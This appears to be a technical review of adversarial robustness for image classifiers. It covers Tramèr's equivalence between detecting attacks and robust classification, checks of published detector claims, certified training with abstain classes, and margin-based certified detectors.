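Tramèr proved in 2022 that, if computing time doesn't matter, detecting attacks within a budget of ε is as hard as classifying correctly within a budget of ε/2. Many researchers had treated detection as the easier task because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an image, while a robust classifier has to label it correctly anyway.

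### The two goals

Let f(x) be the output of a classifier and its detector together, either a label or ⊥, which means "refuse". The system is robust with detection on an image x with true label y if

- f(x) = y, and
- f(x′) is either y or ⊥ for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where d is the chosen distance. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of such images. A classifier g that cannot refuse is robust on x if g(x′) = y for every such x′, and its robust accuracy is the share of images on which it is robust.

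### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr turns any system f with a detector into a classifier g. The classifier first runs f on an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered. If f returns a label, g returns that label. If f rejects x̂, g searches for an image within ε/2 of x̂ that f accepts, and returns f's label for that image. If no such image exists, g guesses.

Suppose f is robust with detection at ε on an image x, and an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂.

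1. If f accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If f refuses x̂, there is always something for the search to find, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts x.
3. The search may find some other accepted image x′. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. Since f accepts x′, it must label it y.

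So g is robust at ε/2 on every image where f is robust with detection at ε. Its clean accuracy is at least as high as f's, because g outputs f's label whenever f gives one.

Suppose each input is a single number. The clean input is 0 for class A and 10 for class B. The system labels everything up to 1 as A and everything from 9 up as B, and refuses everything in between. It is robust with detection at a budget of 8, since an attacker can raise the A input only to 8 and lower the B input only to 2, and the system refuses both values.

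If the attacker moves the A input by half that budget, to 4, the system refuses it, so the new classifier searches between 0 and 8. In that range, the system accepts only inputs from 0 to 1 and labels them all A, so the classifier correctly answers A.

### From a classifier to a detector

The reverse construction starts from a classifier g that is robust at ε/2. The new system runs g on the input and then looks for an image within ε/2 that g labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the input. Otherwise, it returns g's label.

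Take an image x on which g is robust at ε/2. The system accepts x and labels it correctly, because g gives every image within ε/2 of x the same correct label. Suppose an attacker moves x to x̂, at most ε away, and the system accepts x̂ with a wrong label. Then g must give that wrong label to every image within ε/2 of x̂, including the one halfway between x and x̂. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, where g gives the correct label, so this is impossible.

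In the example with numbers, let g label everything below 5 as A and the rest as B, which makes g robust at a budget of 4. The new system refuses every input from 1 up to, but not including, 9, so it is almost the same as the system in the previous example. The new system detects attacks up to a budget of 8.

This direction can reduce clean accuracy. If another clean input of class A were at 2, g would label it correctly, but the new system would refuse it because 2 is within 4 of the boundary. The theorem guarantees only that the system's clean accuracy is at least g's *robust* accuracy.

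### Why the factor is two

The same factor appears in codes that protect messages against noise. A simple code sends 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise turns 000 into 011, the receiver can tell that something went wrong, because only 000 and 111 are valid. But the nearest valid message is 111, so the receiver would correct 011 to the wrong message. If noise flips only one digit, the nearest valid message is the right one. The code can therefore detect two flipped digits but correct only one. In Tramèr's analogy, clean images are the valid messages and an attack is the noise.

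The number example shows that the factor can't be improved in general. With a budget of 5, an attacker can move both clean inputs, 0 and 10, to 5, so any classifier must get one of them wrong. A detector that rejects every input strictly between 0 and 10 is robust to any budget below 10.

Tramèr's conclusion that a detection option does not help robustness, "or at least, not much", seems too strong, because doubling the budget can matter a lot. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in the paper's comparison has a robust accuracy of 66% at an L2 budget of 0.85 and 30% at 1.45. The theorem turns this classifier into a slow detector with a robust accuracy of at least 66% at a budget of 1.7, where the classifier alone would get at most 30%.

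Detection's advantage depends on the detector being allowed to reject any altered image. Under Joosse's stricter false-alarm question, rejecting an altered image counts as a false alarm if the classifier still labels it correctly. A detector with no missed attacks and no false alarms within ε therefore flags exactly the images that the classifier gets wrong. With only two classes, reversing every flagged label would then give a classifier that is robust at the full ε.

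*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that if a classifier's boundaries stay fixed, enlarging the region where it abstains lowers the error on attacked inputs but raises the error on clean ones. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which count refusing a clean input as an error, and it doesn't rule out a better classifier that lowers both errors.

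Limits on robust classification that come from a shortage of data also apply to detection. If every classifier with a certain clean accuracy has a robust error of at least β at ε, every detector with that clean accuracy has an error of at least β at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.) This does not hold for limits that come from a shortage of computing time, because the constructed classifier is slow.

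### A check on published claims

The theorem lets a reader compare a new detector with the best robust classifiers, which researchers have tested much more thoroughly. Most papers on detectors report error rates instead of robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr uses a lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate − clean error

The bound is pessimistic because it counts an image twice if, for example, the classifier mislabels it and the detector also flags it. But it also assumes that the designers measured the reported miss rate under the worst possible attack.

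Miller and colleagues claimed a robust accuracy of 75% for their CIFAR-10 detector at an L2 budget of 2.9. If that were true, the slow classifier built from it would have a robust accuracy of at least 75% at a budget of 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30%. Miller and colleagues had therefore either made a huge, unreported advance in robust classification or overestimated their detector's robustness.

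Raghuram and colleagues tested their detector with adaptive attacks. On CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 4, they reported a clean error of 5%, a miss rate of at most 19% and a false-alarm rate of at most 20%. By the bound, these figures imply a classifier with 56% accuracy under attack at a budget of 2, where the best existing classifier reaches 10%. On MNIST they used a budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can often replace a "3" with a genuine "8", which no detector could flag without also flagging clean images.

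Tramèr checked 14 detectors in this way and found that 12 implied a classifier better than the best one known. The paper describes the implied classifiers as far better, which is true of most. For nine of the 12, at least one claim implied a classifier that beat the best known one by 11 percentage points or more, but for the other three the margin was only two to seven points.

Passing the check is not evidence that a detector works. Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated one of the two detectors that passed, the noise-based detector by Roth and colleagues, in 2020. Its claim of 66% at 8/255 was false but not implausible.

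### Do newer classifiers change the verdicts?

Robust classifiers have improved since 2022, so some claims might now look less surprising. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the best results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with a standard set of four attacks. These are 75.28% for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, 87.28% for CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5, and 62.12% for ImageNet at 4/255. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

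Few of these budgets match the ones needed for the comparison, but robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows. A claim that implies 81% at 10/255 therefore still exceeds a record of 75.28% at 8/255. These are the claims that the newer results help to judge:

| Images | Detector's budget | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget, 2022 | Claim compared with newer records |
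|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% | Still higher |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% | Still lower |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% | Still higher |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% | Still higher |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% | Still higher |
| ImageNet | L∞ 2/255 | 68% | 55% | Probably matched |
| ImageNet | L∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% | Still lower |
| ImageNet | L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% | Still higher |

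The claim of 96% is still too high because none of the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Bunzel lists labels 96% of *clean* images correctly. The ImageNet claim of 68% requires a classifier with 68% accuracy at 1/255. The current record holder gets 78.8% on clean images and 62.12% at 4/255, so its accuracy at 1/255 is probably in the seventies.

The records don't settle the other eight claims, including the claim of 75% at an L2 budget of 2.9. At a budget of 0.5, the best CIFAR-10 result has risen by about seven points, from 80.4% to 87.28%. A similar rise at 1.45, half of 2.9, would still fall far short of the 75% claim, but it might match the claims that were only slightly above the best classifier in 2022.

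The records may be a little too high. They come from a method in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which acknowledges that the method hides gradients from the attacker, although the paper's adaptive attack reduced accuracy only slightly. Without that method, the three records would be 73.71%, 84.97% and 59.56%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a slightly higher figure, 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for a randomised classifier under a different version of the standard attacks. None of these figures changes a verdict in the table.

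*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 will level off near 90%, however large the networks and datasets become. Human accuracy also levelled off near 90% in the paper's small study, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer looked like their original class. A detector with more than 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier that recovers labels people can't. The first explanation to check for such a figure is that the attack used to test the detector was too weak.

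### Could a slow classifier really be that good?

An implausible claim is suspect but not refuted, because the classifier it implies may be too slow to run. Robust classification may be much easier with unlimited computing time. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, because the main obstacle seems to be a lack of data. CIFAR-10 classifiers can learn to resist every attack on their training images and still fail against attacks on new images.

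Later work complicates this argument by showing that computing power can partly replace new data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) raised the best robust accuracy at 8/255 by 4.58 points, to 70.69%, by training on 50 million generated images and no external datasets. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images and reached about 74%. But these projects used the computing power for training, whereas the slow classifier uses it on each new image after training.

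Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that computing after the input arrives can help. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task on which a defence that does extra work on each batch of inputs is robust, while no fixed model with the same training budget is. The task was designed for the proof and is generative, so each input can have many valid answers. The result shows that the premise can fail, but it is weak evidence about image classifiers.

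An earlier version of that paper, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), compared detecting attacks with answering correctly despite them. The two were equivalent for classification, in line with Tramèr's result, but not for generative tasks. The paper gives a generative task where a defender can answer correctly despite attacks but cannot detect them.

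The construction also suggests a direct test of a suspect detector. A tester moves a clean image by up to ε/2 until the detector rejects it, then uses gradients to search within ε/2 of the result for an image that the detector accepts. Any accepted image will do, so the search doesn't have to be exhaustive. If the system gives that image a wrong label, the tester has found a missed attack within ε of the original. If the label is right every time, even when an attacker deliberately tries to mislead the search, the tester has a practical robust classifier.

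### Distances for which the proof fails

The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches. An attacker with a patch can change the pixels inside one small square as much as they like, so the natural measure of the attack is the size of the square. This measure violates the triangle inequality. In a 28 by 28 image, a patch one pixel wide can change either the top left pixel or the bottom right pixel, but changing both takes a patch 28 pixels wide, where the triangle inequality would allow at most two. An image that the slow classifier finds in its search could therefore differ from the original by more than any patch the detector was built to handle. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar result holds for patches.

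Turning a classifier into a detector also requires a point halfway between the clean and the attacked image. Such a point always exists for the L∞ and L2 distances, but the paper states the theorem for any distance, which is too general. Suppose the distance is the number of changed pixels and the budget is one. Different images always differ by at least one pixel, so every accurate classifier is automatically robust at ε/2. The constructed detector would never find a differently labelled image nearby, so it would never refuse an input and would miss every successful one-pixel attack.

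### Building on the theorem

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, designed a defence by turning a classifier into a detector. Their system also adapts to the unlabelled test images, which an attacker may already have altered, before it labels them. It decides whether to refuse an image by running PGD to search for a nearby image with a different label. PGD is much faster than an exact search but may miss one.

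On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the system reached a robust accuracy of 73.9%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that this is below 79%, the most that the theorem would allow without implying a new record at 4/255. The contribution of refusal alone is less clear. For an adversarially trained classifier that can refuse inputs but does not adapt to the test images, the paper gives 63.4% in one table and 45.8% in another. The same kind of classifier without refusal scored 44.8%.

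### Certified classifiers and detectors

Certified results allow a cleaner comparison because they don't depend on the strength of an attack. Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 classifier by Zhang and colleagues with the certified detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues:

| Detector's L∞ budget | Certified with detection | Certified without detection, at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
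| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The figures match the factor of two almost exactly, and the detector runs quickly. But the theorem doesn't predict this match, because it concerns what unlimited computing could achieve, while certified accuracy depends heavily on how much a verifier can prove in a reasonable time. Tramèr acknowledges that a slow method could certify much more, for example by checking every image within the budget.

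This match ended when *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reported a classifier with a certified accuracy of 41.78% at 8/255, up from 33%. The classifier does better at 8/255 than the earlier detector, without refusing any inputs. By the theorem, it also implies a slow detector that reaches at least 41.78% at 16/255, almost ten points more than the 32% in the table.

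## Can a network be trained so that its detection is provable?

Networks can be trained this way, but so far only on small images and with a large loss of accuracy on unaltered images. In 2021, Sheikholeslami and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with an abstain class and proved that, for 36% of test images, no change of up to 8/255 per pixel leads to an undetected wrong label. The same network labels only 44% of unaltered images correctly, while ordinary classifiers reach about 95%.

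Laidlaw and Feizi had tested their earlier abstain class only with attacks, whereas Sheikholeslami and colleagues made the proof part of the training.

### The condition to prove

Let z_y be the score of the true class, z_a the score of the abstain class and z_k the score of a wrong class k. The system makes a mistake under attack only if some wrong class gets the highest score. A proof therefore has to show, for every image within the budget and every wrong class k, that

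max(z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k) ≥ 0.

In words, either the true class or the abstain class scores at least as high as class k. A robust classifier without an abstain class must meet the stricter condition z_y − z_k ≥ 0.

The winning class can differ from one altered image to the next. The true class might win for images close to the original, and the abstain class for images further away, where attacks begin to work. The condition also allows the network to refuse the original image, which affects how to read the results below.

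### Interval bound propagation

Branch and bound is too slow to run on every image at every training step. Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs much less computation, roughly two passes through the network per image. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network, starting with the pixels and working forward one layer at a time. For the lower bound of a weighted sum, it uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. For the upper bound, it does the reverse. It then applies the ReLU to both bounds.

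The two-pixel classifier from earlier has two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Class A scores h₂ and class B scores 2h₁. For the image (0.6, 0.3) and a budget of 0.1, IBP gives these bounds:

| Value | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| h₁ | 0 | 0.1 |
| h₂ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A's lead, h₂ − 2h₁ | −0.1 | 0.5 |

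The last lower bound is negative, so IBP can't prove that the label stays A, even though A's lead never falls below 0.1. The bound of −0.1 combines h₁ = 0.1, which requires x₁ = 0.7, with h₂ = 0.1, which requires x₁ = 0.5. IBP allows this combination because it keeps only the range of each neuron and ignores that both depend on the same pixels. For this classifier the label is safe at any budget below 0.125, but IBP can prove this only up to about 0.083.

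This kind of error builds up from layer to layer, so IBP usually gives useless bounds for a deep network trained in the ordinary way. But the bounds come from sums, products and ReLUs, so a designer can calculate how they change with the weights. Training can then adjust the weights until the bounds are tight enough for a proof.

### Combining the two score differences

Let s = z_y − z_k and t = z_a − z_k. The obvious approach is to compute a lower bound for each and declare success if either bound is at least zero. This works only if one class, either the true class or the abstain class, beats k on every altered image, so it fails when the true class beats k on some images and the abstain class beats k on the rest.

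Suppose the pairs (s, t) that an attacker can reach form a straight line from (1, −2) to (−1, 2). The lowest value of s is −1 and the lowest value of t is −2, so neither bound gives a proof. Now consider the weighted sum ⅔s + ⅓t. It equals zero at both ends of the line, and therefore everywhere in between. The larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, so max(s, t) is at least zero along the whole line. (At the midpoint all three scores are tied, so the proof succeeds with nothing to spare.)

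The verifier has to add s and t before it computes the bound, so that the rise in one can cancel the fall in the other. Averaging the two separate bounds with the same weights would give −4/3.

The two-pixel classifier shows how this works with IBP. We add an abstain class with the score 4h₁ − 0.01 and raise the budget to 0.14, which is enough to fool the classifier. IBP now puts h₁ between 0 and 0.18, and h₂ between 0.02 and 0.58.

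- A's lead over B is h₂ − 2h₁, which could be as low as −0.34.
- The abstain class's lead over B is 2h₁ − 0.01, which could be as low as −0.01.
- The average of the two leads is ½h₂ − 0.005, which is at least 0.005.

The average no longer contains h₁, and its IBP lower bound is positive. This proves that B never has the highest score, so the network either outputs A or rejects the input.

Any nonnegative weights that sum to one give a valid bound, so the verifier can search for the best ones. With a single abstain class, Sheikholeslami and colleagues find the best weights exactly. As the weight on the true class goes from 0 to 1, the bound is piecewise linear, and its slope changes only where the coefficient of some hidden neuron changes sign. The verifier only has to sort these points and compare the bound at each. In the example, the coefficient of h₁ changes sign at a weight of ½, which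 is also the best weight.

The weighted sum does not make the bound any looser. Once IBP has confined each neuron in the last hidden layer to a range, the minimax theorem guarantees that the best weights give exactly the lowest value of max(s, t) within those ranges. If the proof still fails for a safe image with these weights, the ranges are too wide.

### The training loss

The network learns by minimising a sum of three losses:

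L = L_robust + λ₁ · L_abstain + λ₂ · L_clean

L_robust is high if some image within the budget could get a wrong label or a refusal. L_abstain is high only if some image within the budget could get a wrong label without a refusal. L_clean is the usual loss on unaltered images. Finding the worst altered image exactly would take too long, so the first two losses use upper bounds from IBP. Lowering these bounds also limits the true worst-case losses.

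With L_abstain alone, the network could do very well by refusing everything. The other two losses make that expensive. A larger λ₁ therefore encourages refusals, and a larger λ₂ favours clean accuracy. (The text of the 2023 paper discussed next gives λ₂ the opposite effect, which does not fit its own formula.)

### Results on CIFAR-10

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei and colleagues) compares this method with earlier ones and with a new one that uses several abstain classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier proves that no change within the budget leads to an undetected wrong label. The first two methods in each group have no abstain class, so for them an image counts only if every altered version within the budget gets the true label. IBP-CROWN combines IBP with tighter linear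 bounds during training.

| Budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | IBP | 49.5% | 31.6% |
| 8/255 | IBP-CROWN | 46.0% | 33.1% |
| 8/255 | One abstain class | 44.4% | 36.4% |
| 8/255 | Several abstain classes, IBP verifier | 43.3% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | Several abstain classes, β-CROWN verifier | 43.3% | 42.5% |
| 16/255 | IBP | 31.0% | 21.9% |
| 16/255 | IBP-CROWN | 33.9% | 23.2% |
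| 16/255 | One abstain class | 33.6% | 32.1% |
| 16/255 | Several abstain classes, IBP verifier | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| 16/255 | Several abstain classes, β-CROWN verifier | 33.8% | 37.2% |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, adding one abstain class to IBP raises certified accuracy by about five points and lowers clean accuracy by about five. At 16/255, it raises certified accuracy by ten points and clean accuracy slightly. Abstaining probably helps more at the larger budget because a correct label is much harder to guarantee there.

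In the last two rows, certified accuracy is higher than clean accuracy, even though the clean image is itself within the budget. This happens because refusing the clean image counts as an error for clean accuracy but as a success for certified accuracy. In the last row, the network must be refusing at least 3.4% of the unaltered test images, and each one still counts as a success for certified accuracy.

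Certified accuracy in this table is therefore a looser measure than robust accuracy with detection, which requires the right label on the clean image. On the stricter measure, the network in the last row can score at most 33.8%. The figures for one abstain class may be inflated in the same way. The paper also doesn't report how many of the errors on clean images are refusals and how many are wrong labels, although a wrong label would usually be worse for the user.

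The newer certified classifier from the previous section still does better at 8/255 than the network with one abstain class, without refusing anything.

### Several abstain classes

Baharlouei and colleagues show why one abstain class may not be enough with an example in which each input is a single number. Genuine inputs cluster around 0, and attacks cluster around −10 and 10. A network with no hidden layer and one abstain class can only place one threshold on the number line, so it catches the attacks on one side and misses those on the other. If two thirds of the inputs are attacks, it gets about a third of its decisions wrong, which is no better than refusing everything. With two abstain classes, the network can refuse inputs below −5 or above 5, and the error rate falls below 1%.

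In principle, a network with a single abstain class could match one with several by adding a layer that takes the highest of several internal scores, but this layer makes the IBP bounds looser. Suppose a hidden value h lies between 0 and 1, two abstain classes score h and 1 − h, and a wrong class always scores 0.4. At least one abstain score is always 0.5 or more, so the wrong class never has the highest score. If a layer merges the two abstain scores, IBP shows only that their maximum is at least 0, which is too low to rule out the wrong class. If the scores stay separate, the verifier can give each a weight of ½, and their average is always 0.5, which is enough for the proof. In the paper's illustration with 400 data points, IBP failed on 13 points for a network with two abstain classes and on 21 for one with the extra layer.

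The condition to prove is the same as before, except that the maximum now includes every abstain class. The verifier needs one weight for the true class and one for each abstain class, and sorting no longer finds the best combination. Baharlouei and colleagues instead improve the weights step by step. The verifier finds the point within the IBP ranges where the current weighted sum is lowest, then moves weight towards the classes that score best at that point. It can stop at any time, because every set of weights gives a valid bound. (Each step multiplies the old weights, so they have to start above zero. The published algorithm starts the abstain classes at exactly zero, where they would stay.)

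#### Why some classes go unused

Adding abstain classes does not always help. In the number-line example, suppose both abstain classes start out covering the attacks around 10. Moving either threshold slightly does not help cover the attacks around −10, so training does not move either class there. The network ends up with two copies of the same abstain class, a problem the paper calls "model degeneracy". On CIFAR-10, a shallow network did best with four abstain classes and did worse with ten than with one.

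The remedy is a regulariser, an extra loss term that discourages idle abstain classes. For each batch of up to 64 images, it averages the weight that each abstain class receives in the proofs. A class whose average is below a threshold adds a penalty proportional to the square of the shortfall. With a threshold of 5%, for example, a class that averages 2% adds a penalty proportional to 0.03². With this term, the shallow network performed about equally well with anything from four to ten abstain classes. Designers can therefore use as many abstain classes as there are labels, instead of training a new network for each number they want to try.

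#### How large are the gains?

The paper reports that using several abstain classes instead of one raises certified accuracy by more than five percentage points on CIFAR-10 and more than two on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 table supports the first figure only when the networks are checked with different verifiers. When both are checked with IBP, the gain is 2.2 points at 8/255 and 3.4 points at 16/255. The rest comes from β-CROWN, which Baharlouei and colleagues adapted to adjust the class weights together with its own settings. β-CROWN might also have certified more images for the network with one abstain class.

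The figure of 42.5% at 8/255 also needs checking. It implies that no attack can succeed on more than 57.5% of the test images, but in another of the paper's experiments, PGD attacked a network with several abstain classes at the same budget and succeeded on 60.3%. The clean accuracies differ by 0.3 points, so the two networks are not identical, but such a small difference makes a robustness gap of almost three points surprising, and the paper does not explain it. The IBP figure of 38.6% seems safer to rely on because it is consistent with the attack result.

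On MNIST, the paper also tested deep networks with PGD at a budget of 0.4:

| Method | Clean error | PGD success rate |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, no abstain class | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| One abstain class | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| Several abstain classes | 5.0% | 3.9% |

The first abstain class makes a clear difference here, but it also doubles the number of errors on clean digits. Adding more abstain classes changes little.

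Baharlouei and colleagues say that training takes so much computation that the method is limited to datasets such as these two. A CIFAR-10 network needed 3,200 passes through the training images. They also expect a dataset with many more labels to need more abstain classes.

### Inputs that belong to no class

Related work proves limits on a classifier's confidence on out-of-distribution inputs, which belong to none of its classes, such as a photograph of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) used IBP to limit how confident a classifier can become when an attacker alters such an input. The networks had to be shallow, which reduced accuracy. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2022)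 introduced a successor, ProoD, which keeps an ordinary deep classifier and adds a small second network that estimates the probability p that an input belongs to any of the K classes. The system multiplies the classifier's probabilities by p and spreads the other 1 − p evenly over the classes, so its confidence cannot exceed p + (1 − p)/K. If IBP proves that p stays below 0.2 for every change within the budget, a ten-class system's confidence is at most 28%, whatever the deep classifier outputs.

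ProoD has a clean accuracy of 95.0% on CIFAR-10, the same as an ordinary classifier. Without an attack, it is more confident about a random CIFAR-10 image than about a random house number 98.3% of the time. If an attacker may change each pixel of the house number by up to 0.01, this rate is provably at least 53.3%, while an ordinary classifier's rate falls to 0.3% under actual attacks. But the guarantee only covers ranking pairs of images, and a deployed system has to accept or refuse each input by comparing its confidence with a fixed threshold. Meinke and colleagues found that no existing method, including ProoD, gave a useful proven limit on the share of altered inputs that would be accepted this way.

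ProoD's guarantee also covers a different attack from the one Sheikholeslami and colleagues address. It limits what an attacker can do with an input that should have no label, but it does not apply when the attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the classifier calls it a dog. This is largely why ProoD can keep its accuracy, since its second network does not have to resist changes to genuine images.

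Few researchers seem to have developed the abstain class itself further since 2023. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, make detectors of out-of-distribution inputs harder to attack by adding random noise and taking the median score, but they test this with attacks rather than prove it. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) lets a classifier abstain when an input is unusually far from its nearest training example, as measured inside the network. Its proof covers only changes *above* a minimum size, so it doesn't rule out attacks that use smaller changes. Training for provable robustness is also still mostly limited to small images. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which trains classifiers without a detector, uses MNIST, CIFAR-10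 and TinyImageNet. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, avoid special training by certifying detection for existing classifiers.

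## Can a proof of robustness be turned into a detector?

Yes. For each incoming input, the system tries to prove that no change within the perturbation budget alters the label, and it refuses the input if the proof fails. Such a detector misses no attack within the budget. But it also refuses every clean input that has an adversarial example within the budget, so with an ordinary classifier it can refuse most clean inputs.

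### Refusing what the certifier cannot prove

A certifier is a verifier that tries to prove that an input's label stays the same for every change up to ε. Researchers usually run certifiers on clean test images with known labels. Wong and Kolter point out that a certifier also works on an input of unknown origin, because the proof can start from the classifier's predicted label.

Suppose an attacker takes an image that the classifier correctly labels "7" and changes it by at most ε, so that the classifier labels it "1". The original is within ε of the altered image and has a different label, so no sound certifier can prove that the label "1" is stable within that distance. The system therefore rejects the altered image, however the attacker found it.

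The certifier has to be sound, but it doesn't have to be complete. If it returns "unknown", the system rejects the input, which may cause a false alarm but never a missed attack. The rule does not catch the classifier's own mistakes. If the classifier labels a clean 7 as "1" and no small change alters that label, the system accepts the image.

Wong and Kolter do not report false alarms directly, but their error rates imply them. They give the share of test images for which they could not prove that the correct label is stable. Subtracting the share that the classifier mislabels when clean leaves the images that it labels correctly and the detector would refuse:

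| Data | L∞ budget | Refused despite a correct label, ordinary training | Refused despite a correct label, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.9% | 4.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 90.6% | 12.8% |
| Smartphone sensor readings | 0.05 | 76.6% | 14.1% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 84.0% | 20.3% |

With ordinary training, the detector would refuse every correctly labelled image in three of the four datasets. On MNIST, PGD made the ordinary classifier fail on 81.7% of the images, so most of the refused images do have an adversarial example nearby. A loose certifier explains only a small part of the refusals.

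### A threshold on the margin

Given a Lipschitz constant, the test takes almost no extra computation, because the system needs only the margin, which it can calculate from the classifier's scores. Zhang and colleagues derive the test from a limit on how large an attacked image's margin can be. Let q(x) be the margin of a clean image x with top class A, and q(x̂) the margin of an attacked version x̂ with top class B.

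1. On the clean image, A leads B by at least q(x).
2. On the attacked image, B leads A by at least q(x̂).
3. The attack has therefore changed the gap between the two scores by at least q(x) + q(x̂).
4. If the network has an L2 Lipschitz constant of L, a change of size ε moves the list of scores by an L2 distance of at most Lε. The gap changes most if one score falls and the other rises by the same amount, and it then changes by √2 · Lε.

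This gives q(x̂) ≤ cLε − q(x), with c = √2. For L∞ distances, c is 2.

With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, cLε is 0.424. If the clean image has a margin of 0.3, any successful attack on it has a margin of at most 0.124. If the clean margin is above 0.424, this limit is negative and no attack can succeed. The clean margin isn't available to the detector, but because a margin is never negative, no successful attack can have a margin above 0.424. Refusing every input with a margin of 0.424 or less therefore catches every successful attack.

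A threshold of half that, 0.212, is enough if the guarantee covers only inputs that the system accepts when clean. Such an input has a margin above 0.212, so an attack that changes its predicted class has a margin below 0.424 − 0.212 = 0.212, and the system refuses it. Tramèr's construction of a detector from a robust classifier relies on the same halving, and *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) uses it to train classifiers that can refuse an input. Robust accuracy with detection counts only images that the system accepts when clean, so the lower threshold is enough for that measure.

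The choice of threshold matters when the attacker picks the starting image. Suppose someone wants to upload a forbidden photograph that a moderation system recognises with a margin of 0.1. The system would reject the unaltered photograph at either threshold. An altered version might be labelled "harmless" with a margin of up to 0.324, which is enough to pass the lower threshold but not the higher one.

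Both thresholds require L to be a true upper bound. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that attackers can exploit errors in some earlier certifiers. Those certifiers often used power iteration, which approximates how much a layer can stretch its input and can underestimate it. If a certifier calculates L as 0.9 when its true value is 1, the threshold at ε = 0.3 drops from 0.424 to 0.382, and the detector misses an attack with a margin of 0.4. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it is sound.

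### Fully certified results

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on SortNet, a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, using CIFAR-10. They compared it with what they present as a different rule, which calculates SortNet's certified radius for each input and refuses the input if the radius is below ε. Both rules caught every attack, but their false alarms differed:

| L2 budget | Clean images refused, margin rule | Clean images refused, certified-radius rule |
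|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 59.0% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 86.0% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 100.0% |

These budgets are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each one by about 2.3/255.

The gap between the columns is hard to explain, because the paper's formulas imply that the two rules should reject exactly the same images when applied to the same network. The certified radius is the margin divided by cL, so a radius below ε is equivalent to a margin below cLε.

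Two possible explanations do not fit well. The first is that the margin rule used the halved threshold. It would then refuse 86% of images at ε = 1.0, as the radius rule does at 0.5, but the table gives 95%. The second is that the two columns measure distance differently. According to *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), SortNet generalises a type of network based on L∞ distances, for which c would be 2 instead of √2. That would change the threshold by a factor of 1.41, but the margin rule at 0.5 refuses about as many images as the radius rule at 0.3, which is a factor of 1.67.

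The paper's discussion gives the fully certified detector a false-alarm rate of 35% to 41% at ε = 0.5, but the table lists 58.5%. The lower figures match two uncertified variants in the same table. Until someone explains the discrepancy, a user who needs the full guarantee should probably plan for the higher rates in the table's right-hand column.

### Ordinary classifiers

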